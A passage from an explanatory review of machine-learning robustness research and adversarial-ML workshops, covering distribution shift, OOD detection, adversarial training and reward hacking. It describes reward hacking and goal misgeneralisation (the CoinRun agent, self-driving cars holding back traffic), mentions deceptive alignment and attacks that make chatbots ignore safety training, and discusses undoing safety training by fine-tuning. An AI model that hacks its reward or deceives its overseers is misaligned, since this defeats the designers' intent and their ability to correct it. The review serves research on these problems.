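| ImageNet | A newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
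| Wildlife cameras, from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. More training data, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not above it. A method that raises accuracy on shifted data only as much as the line predicts has therefore improved accuracy in general, without adding any special robustness.

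Miller and colleagues offered a simple theory of why such lines might arise. Take two classes that form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. Let the shift multiply the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, and also move the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

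where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to about 87.5%, and one with 99% drops to about 94.8%. The relation can break down if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction. It can also break down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, which may explain one of the exceptions. When the researchers added random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 images independently, R² was only 0.44. With noise that varied across pixels in the same way as the images themselves, it was 0.93.

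The most worrying exception was in breast cancer detection, where models that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95% accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Predicting accuracy from the line therefore can't replace testing on the new data, especially in medicine. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that the models most accurate on familiar data do worst on shifted data.

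### Measuring OOD detection

An OOD detector gives each input a score, higher for inputs that look familiar, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar ones that it accepts, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing achieves 50% and a perfect detector achieves 100%. Suppose three familiar photographs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

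The simplest score is the classifier's top softmax probability. Another common one, the Mahalanobis score, measures the distance from the network's representation of an input just before the final layer to the nearest class average, allowing for how much the training data vary in each direction.

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) studied unfamiliar inputs that resemble the familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, house numbers are easy to detect, and several methods already had an AUROC close to 99%. The similar photographs of CIFAR-10 are much harder, and the best published result was about 85%. Fort and colleagues took a Vision Transformer already trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and trained it further on CIFAR-100. With the Mahalanobis score it reached 96%, about what the researchers themselves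 scored on a slightly easier version of the task. Adding one example image of each unfamiliar class raised this to 98.7%. On a test with DNA sequences, a similar approach improved the AUROC from 66% to 77%.

The initial training doesn't explain the whole gain, because a ResNet with the same initial training and slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached only 90%. But as Miller and colleagues point out, all of CIFAR-10's classes also occur in ImageNet, so the transformer had probably learned about cars and frogs before it was tested on them as unfamiliar objects. The result may not carry over to objects that were also missing from the initial training.

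A detector with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 unfamiliar and 495 familiar ones, so most alarms are false. Tests often use a much higher share of unfamiliar inputs. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, a 2026 paper on OOD detection, used test batches of 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images.

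### Does any detector win everywhere?

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers had been calling methods the best after testing them on too few datasets. They compared methods on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, using the same type of network throughout and no unfamiliar examples for tuning. No method beat another on all 16. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on 12 pairs. With only a tenth of the training data, it beat ODIN on only three, probably because estimating how the data vary in every direction takes many examples.

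Two artificial datasets show why the ranking can flip. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier is more confident about them than about the familiar points, for much the same reason that ReLU networks are overconfident far from their training data. The softmax score therefore has an AUROC of 0%, while a score based on distance has 100%. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray training examples. There the softmax score has an AUROC of 100% and the distance score has 32.5%.

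Tajwar and colleagues concluded that OOD detection is too broad a problem to have one best method, and that researchers should study narrower versions of it. That seems right, since "unlike the training data" can mean almost anything. The criticism continues in a 2025 paper that cites theirs, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

### Are Bayesian networks good detectors?

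The 2019 dispute over Bayesian neural networks was mostly about bad approximations. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) asked whether even exact inference would help. The networks favoured by the posterior can agree on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, contrary to the usual argument that they disagree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose, for example, that only two functions are possible, they differ at every input, and the data come from one of them. Once the data have ruled out the other, no uncertainty remains at any input, familiar or not.

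Real networks can represent far more functions, so the researchers also needed experiments. With a suitable prior, a Bayesian neural network turns into a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, which makes exact calculation possible in regression. The behaviour of a Gaussian process depends on its kernel, a function that determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. With the common squared-exponential kernel, which depends only on distance, uncertainty starts out equal everywhere and shrinks only near the data, as a detector requires. The kernel that corresponds to a ReLU network lacks both properties. In tests on two clusters of points, its uncertainty matched the location of the data less well. Finite networks sampled with HMC behaved similarly, even at moderate widths.

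The experiments used only low-dimensional regression problems, so they don't show what happens with photographs. But a better approximation to the posterior may not make a better detector, so claims that it does need evidence. The choice of prior also matters, and a Bayesian approach can still have advantages. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores beat the corresponding non-Bayesian scores on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 when there were at most 5,000 training images.

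### CoinRun and the wrong goal

One 2021 poster, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with a failure that accuracy and confidence don't capture. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that takes actions in an environment. The work appeared at ICML 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021).

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to get there reliably, even on levels it had never seen. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

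The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the training data favoured getting the coin. The agent had apparently learned to go right, which may be easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is encouraging, but it works only if the designers know which coincidence to remove from the training data.

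A further test showed that "the agent's goal" can be a simplification, because the agent's two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor chose the actions, and the critic estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept moving it to the right in all 114 cases where it got that far.

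Langosco and colleagues argued that such failures may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to do harm. The conference version also added a formal definition. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new setting, but a model of goal-directed behaviour explains its actions better than a model of a mechanical policy without a goal. The definition worked in a small grid world, but the calculation it requires is impractical in large environments.

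They took the new name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards. Shah's team reproduced the CoinRun result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers instead let an agent keep learning on the changed levels without reward, and it then pursued the coin correctly. Like the adaptation to corrupted images, this requires access to the new setting before the agent has to perform well in it.

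### Later venues

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, set out a wider agenda covering robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Distribution shift and adversarial examples fall under robustness, and calibration and OOD detection under monitoring. UDL's main subjects thus became part of a programme that also covers what goals AI systems pursue and how society should handle those systems. The ML Safety Workshop at the 2022 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) was organised around the same four areas. There have since been separate meetings on uncertainty in language models, including the UncertaiNLP workshop at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025.

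## The 2022 and 2023 workshops on adversarial machine learning

UDL last met in 2021. That year ICML also hosted a workshop devoted to attacks, for which *A Blessing in Disguise* lists twelve organisers, including Dan Hendrycks of UDL and Eric Wong. Wong then helped organise AdvML-Frontiers, which first met in Baltimore on 22 July 2022. *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) names six other organisers: Sijia Liu of Michigan State University, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, Dongxiao Zhu of Wayne State University, Kathrin Grosse of the University of Cagliari, Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard, and Sanmi Koyejo of the University of Illinois and Google.

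None of the seven had organised UDL, though some of UDL's subjects came up again. Matthias Hein, for example, returned with a paper on OOD detection that provably resists attack. The day had eight keynotes, six by video, and the organisers accepted 53 papers.

The second edition took place on 28 July 2023 in Honolulu. ICML (2023) lists Baharan Mirzasoleiman in place of Lakkaraju, with the other six organisers unchanged. The workshop again had eight keynotes, along with five contributed talks and about 80 posters.

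### Attacks as tools

The 2022 call for papers presented deceptive inputs as both a threat to models and a way to improve them. It listed fairness and explanation among the possible benefits, and privacy, education and healthcare among the uses of "adversarial ML for good".

The same techniques can serve these goals because they all involve searching for a model's weak points. Developers can make a hiring model fairer by training a second network to predict applicants' sex from the model's internal signals, while training the model to prevent accurate predictions. They can explain why a bank's model refused a loan by searching for the smallest change to the application that reverses the decision. Someone who wants privacy can alter a photograph before posting it so that face recognition fails.

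The organisers also invited speculative work through a separate Blue Sky Ideas track for papers on long-term problems and neglected questions. These papers did not need to include results and could be up to two pages long, compared with six for regular papers. Seven papers were accepted to the track, including one on threat modelling for AI and one on teamwork among agents when some are hostile. Judging by their titles, at least three of the seven were ordinary method papers.

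The best paper award went to *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021), by Yang Liu, Yatong Chen, Zeyu Tang and Kun Zhang, which studies people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision. If a lender's model approves anyone with a score above 600, applicants at 590 have a reason to raise their scores, whether or not doing so makes them more likely to repay. The model therefore causes the people it is used on to differ from those in its training data. Part of the analysis considers the case where people move towards inputs on which the classifier already makes more mistakes. This is plausible near the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to get approved.

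### Adversarial training as a game

Adversarial training is the standard defence against altered inputs. Its usual formulation comes from a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry, a keynote speaker in 2022, and colleagues:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + η), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct class and f_θ for the network's output. The attacker picks a change η, no larger than ε, that makes the loss ℓ as large as possible. The defender then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let each pixel change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so the attacker takes a few small steps that each increase the loss. The best-known version of this search is projected gradient descent (PGD).

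The formula describes a zero-sum game, in which any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. Robey, Latorre and colleagues argued that this framing is a mistake in a contributed talk at the 2023 workshop, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023). Both players care about whether the network classifies the image correctly, but a yes-or-no outcome has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore replace it with a smooth loss that, suitably scaled, is never below the classification error. The defender can keep the error down by lowering this upper limit, but the attacker can raise the limit without causing any error.

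Suppose a network has 100 classes and the attacker has two options. The first gives the right class a probability of 0.011, one wrong class 0.009 and the other 98 classes 0.010 each, so the network is still correct even though the loss is 4.5. The second gives the right class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, which makes the network wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first option and fails to make the network misclassify the input.

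Robey and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a different objective, the margin:

margin for class j = score of wrong class j − score of the right class

A positive margin means a misclassification. In the example, the best margin is −0.10 for the first option and 0.04 for the second, so the attacker now correctly chooses the second. The paper's method, BETA (best targeted attack), runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. The defender still minimises the ordinary loss on the altered image.

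The main benefit concerns robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained against ten-step attacks. "Best" is the version that did best on held-out data, and "final" is the network at the end of training. TRADES and MART are refinements of standard adversarial training, and APGD is an adaptive version of PGD.

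| Training method | Unaltered images, best | PGD, best | PGD, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.7 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| TRADES | 81.6 | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| MART | 78.8 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| BETA | 85.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |

BETA training loses almost no robustness by the end. But the standard method achieves about the same robustness with the simple precaution of keeping the best version of the network, and BETA's remaining advantage is somewhat higher accuracy on unaltered images. The size of the overfitting is also uncertain, because the final standard network did better against APGD, supposedly the stronger attack, than against plain PGD. BETA runs one search per wrong class, which means nine searches on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet, so it needs more compute as the number of classes grows.

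Robey and colleagues also used BETA to test nine leading networks that other groups had made robust. Its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that takes far more computation. However, one of those four attacks, a targeted form of APGD, did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps. The theory seems more useful for explaining why targeted attacks work than for designing stronger ones. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024 and became a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

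### Confidence in adversarially trained networks

Stutz and colleagues had trained networks to be less confident on attacked images. Ordinary adversarial training also lowers confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with normally trained networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks had an average ECE of 0.19 on unaltered images and 0.27 under a PGD attack, against 0.67 and 0.68 for the normally trained networks.

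These values can't be the usual ECE. If a network is overconfident throughout and gets 95% of images right, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 points, so its ECE can't be more than 0.05. Normally trained networks reach about that accuracy on CIFAR-10. The figures presumably come from a different version of the measure, and only the comparison between the two groups is informative.

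Even in that comparison, adversarial training may not explain the whole difference, because some of the robust networks had extra training data and their counterparts had none. Grabinski and colleagues also defined overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers, which falls if a network becomes less confident about everything, and the robust networks were less confident in general. Temperature scaling can also lower confidence, without retraining. The study used uncorrected softmax probabilities, so it doesn't show that adversarial training works better than temperature scaling.

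A fairer test is whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On unaltered images, robust and ordinary networks did about equally well. Under PGD, the robust networks' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, while ordinary networks were often more confident when wrong than when right. Against an attack that makes random changes and was not used to train any of the networks, the ordinary networks were at least as accurate as the robust ones. The researchers concluded that robust networks overfit to the attacks used in training, and did not think such networks are better calibrated in general.

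An attacker can also target the confidence itself. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 are right, so its ECE is zero. An attacker who can't change any predicted class, but can move each confidence by 0.15, lowers it to 0.65 on the right answers and raises it to 0.95 on the wrong ones. The accuracy is still 80%, but the ECE is now 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.47. A defence that protects only the predicted class would not prevent this. *Certified Calibration*, a poster by Cornelius Emde and four colleagues in ICML's published programme for 2023, concerns upper limits on how bad calibration can get under attack. Unlike a test with known attacks, a proven limit also covers attacks that nobody has tried, provided they stay within the assumed size.

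### Self-destructing models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it loses control over what people do with them. Users can delete a safety filter from the code and undo safety training by fine-tuning the model (training it further). In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed making the weights themselves hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task. They counted the method as successful if the published model gave a misuser no advantage over a network with random weights.

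Their method simulates the misuser during training. In each round, a copy of the model goes through several steps of fine-tuning on the harmful task, giving weights θ₁ to θ_K. The original weights θ then change so as to reduce

loss on the desired task at θ − average loss on the harmful task at θ₁, …, θ_K

The minus sign rewards starting points from which fine-tuning on the harmful task goes badly. The first term keeps the model useful.

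They tested this on a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. The desired task was identifying the person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. With the original pronouns, even a network with random weights could learn gender from ten examples with over 90% accuracy, so the researchers replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their". A simulated misuser had 50 attempts at fine-tuning with different settings. The blocked model did no better on gender than a network with random weights, whatever the amount of data, and it still classified professions well. An older technique, which removes information about gender from the model's internal signals without simulating any fine-tuning, made no visible difference once the misuser had fine-tuned the model.

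Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough to block runs of up to 1,000 steps. This is encouraging, but the experiment was far from the intended use. It covered one pair of tasks and used a model that was tiny by 2022 standards. The developer has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, which is a problem if the task is designing a toxin. The simulated misuser also had little data. For a misuser with plenty of data, the main benefit of a published model is that it saves computation, and Henderson and colleagues left how to remove that benefit for later work. They expected misusers to get round some defences, and described the method as one layer of protection among several. The work appeared in 2023 at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

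### Reward hacking

A model can also pursue the wrong goal without being misused. In the CoinRun experiments at the 2021 workshop, the reward was correct and the agent still learned the wrong goal. A more familiar problem is reward hacking, in which the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the model scores well on it while doing badly by the true standard. For example, a few self-driving cars might be meant to shorten everyone's journeys but be rewarded for the average speed of traffic. They could raise that average by holding other cars back from joining the motorway.

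Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan of Berkeley presented a remedy for reward hacking in a 2023 poster, *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, and developed it further in a later version, *Correlated Proxies* (2024). In the later version, they start from a base policy, meaning an existing way of acting, such as normal human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did. These definitions exclude absurd cases, such as a "proxy" that is the exact opposite of the true reward, and set a clear threshold for failure.

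The obvious precaution is to keep the new policy close to the base policy. Chatbot developers already do this when they train on a reward learned from people's ratings, by penalising differences in how likely the model is to take each action. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time an agent spends in each situation taking each action, with later moments counting for less. This matters because small differences in action can have large consequences. For example, a slight change in a car's steering at one bend would incur only a small penalty under the first method, even if it left the car off the road for the rest of the journey.

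They measure the difference by the chi-squared divergence, χ², and prove a lower limit on the true improvement. With gains in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, it amounts to

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

where r is the correlation between the two rewards. The idea is to split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. A policy can exploit the unrelated part only by changing how often it visits different situations, and √χ² limits how much it can gain that way.

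With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, if the new policy spends all its time in situations that make up half of the base policy's time, χ² is 1 and the true gain is at least 0.5. If those situations make up only a fifth of the base policy's time, χ² is 4 and the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic control, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. In all four, penalising occupancy gave more true reward than penalising actions. In some, it was hard to find an action penalty strength that prevented hacking and still allowed a real improvement.

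The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Calculating r requires knowing the true reward, and a separate network has to estimate the divergence. χ² is also infinite for any policy that reaches a situation the base policy never does, so the limit covers only policies that redistribute their time among familiar situations, and not new strategies, however good. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds directly on the framework.

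### The turn to language models

No paper title at the 2022 workshop mentioned language models. ChatGPT came out that November, and the organisers added prompts, fake images and texts, and large foundation models in general to the 2023 call for papers. Six of the nearly 90 titles in 2023 named language models or GPT. These papers covered hidden backdoors, phishing, watermarks that identify machine-written text, and images that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. Despite the broader call, most of the programme still dealt with older subjects, such as provable robustness and attacks on networks that process graphs.

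In the last keynote of the day, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Zico Kolter reported attacks on safety-trained chatbots that transferred between models. One of the four Blue Sky talks was about monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but would act differently given the chance.

The third edition moved to NeurIPS and took place in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. AdvML Frontiers' *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) gives its theme as large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The organisers asked how to attack and defend such models, and how to use them in attacks and defences. Blue Sky papers could now be up to six pages long, and the track also accepted position papers on current debates. NeurIPS's *3rd Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* lists ten organisers, six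 of whom had helped organise the workshop since the Baltimore edition.
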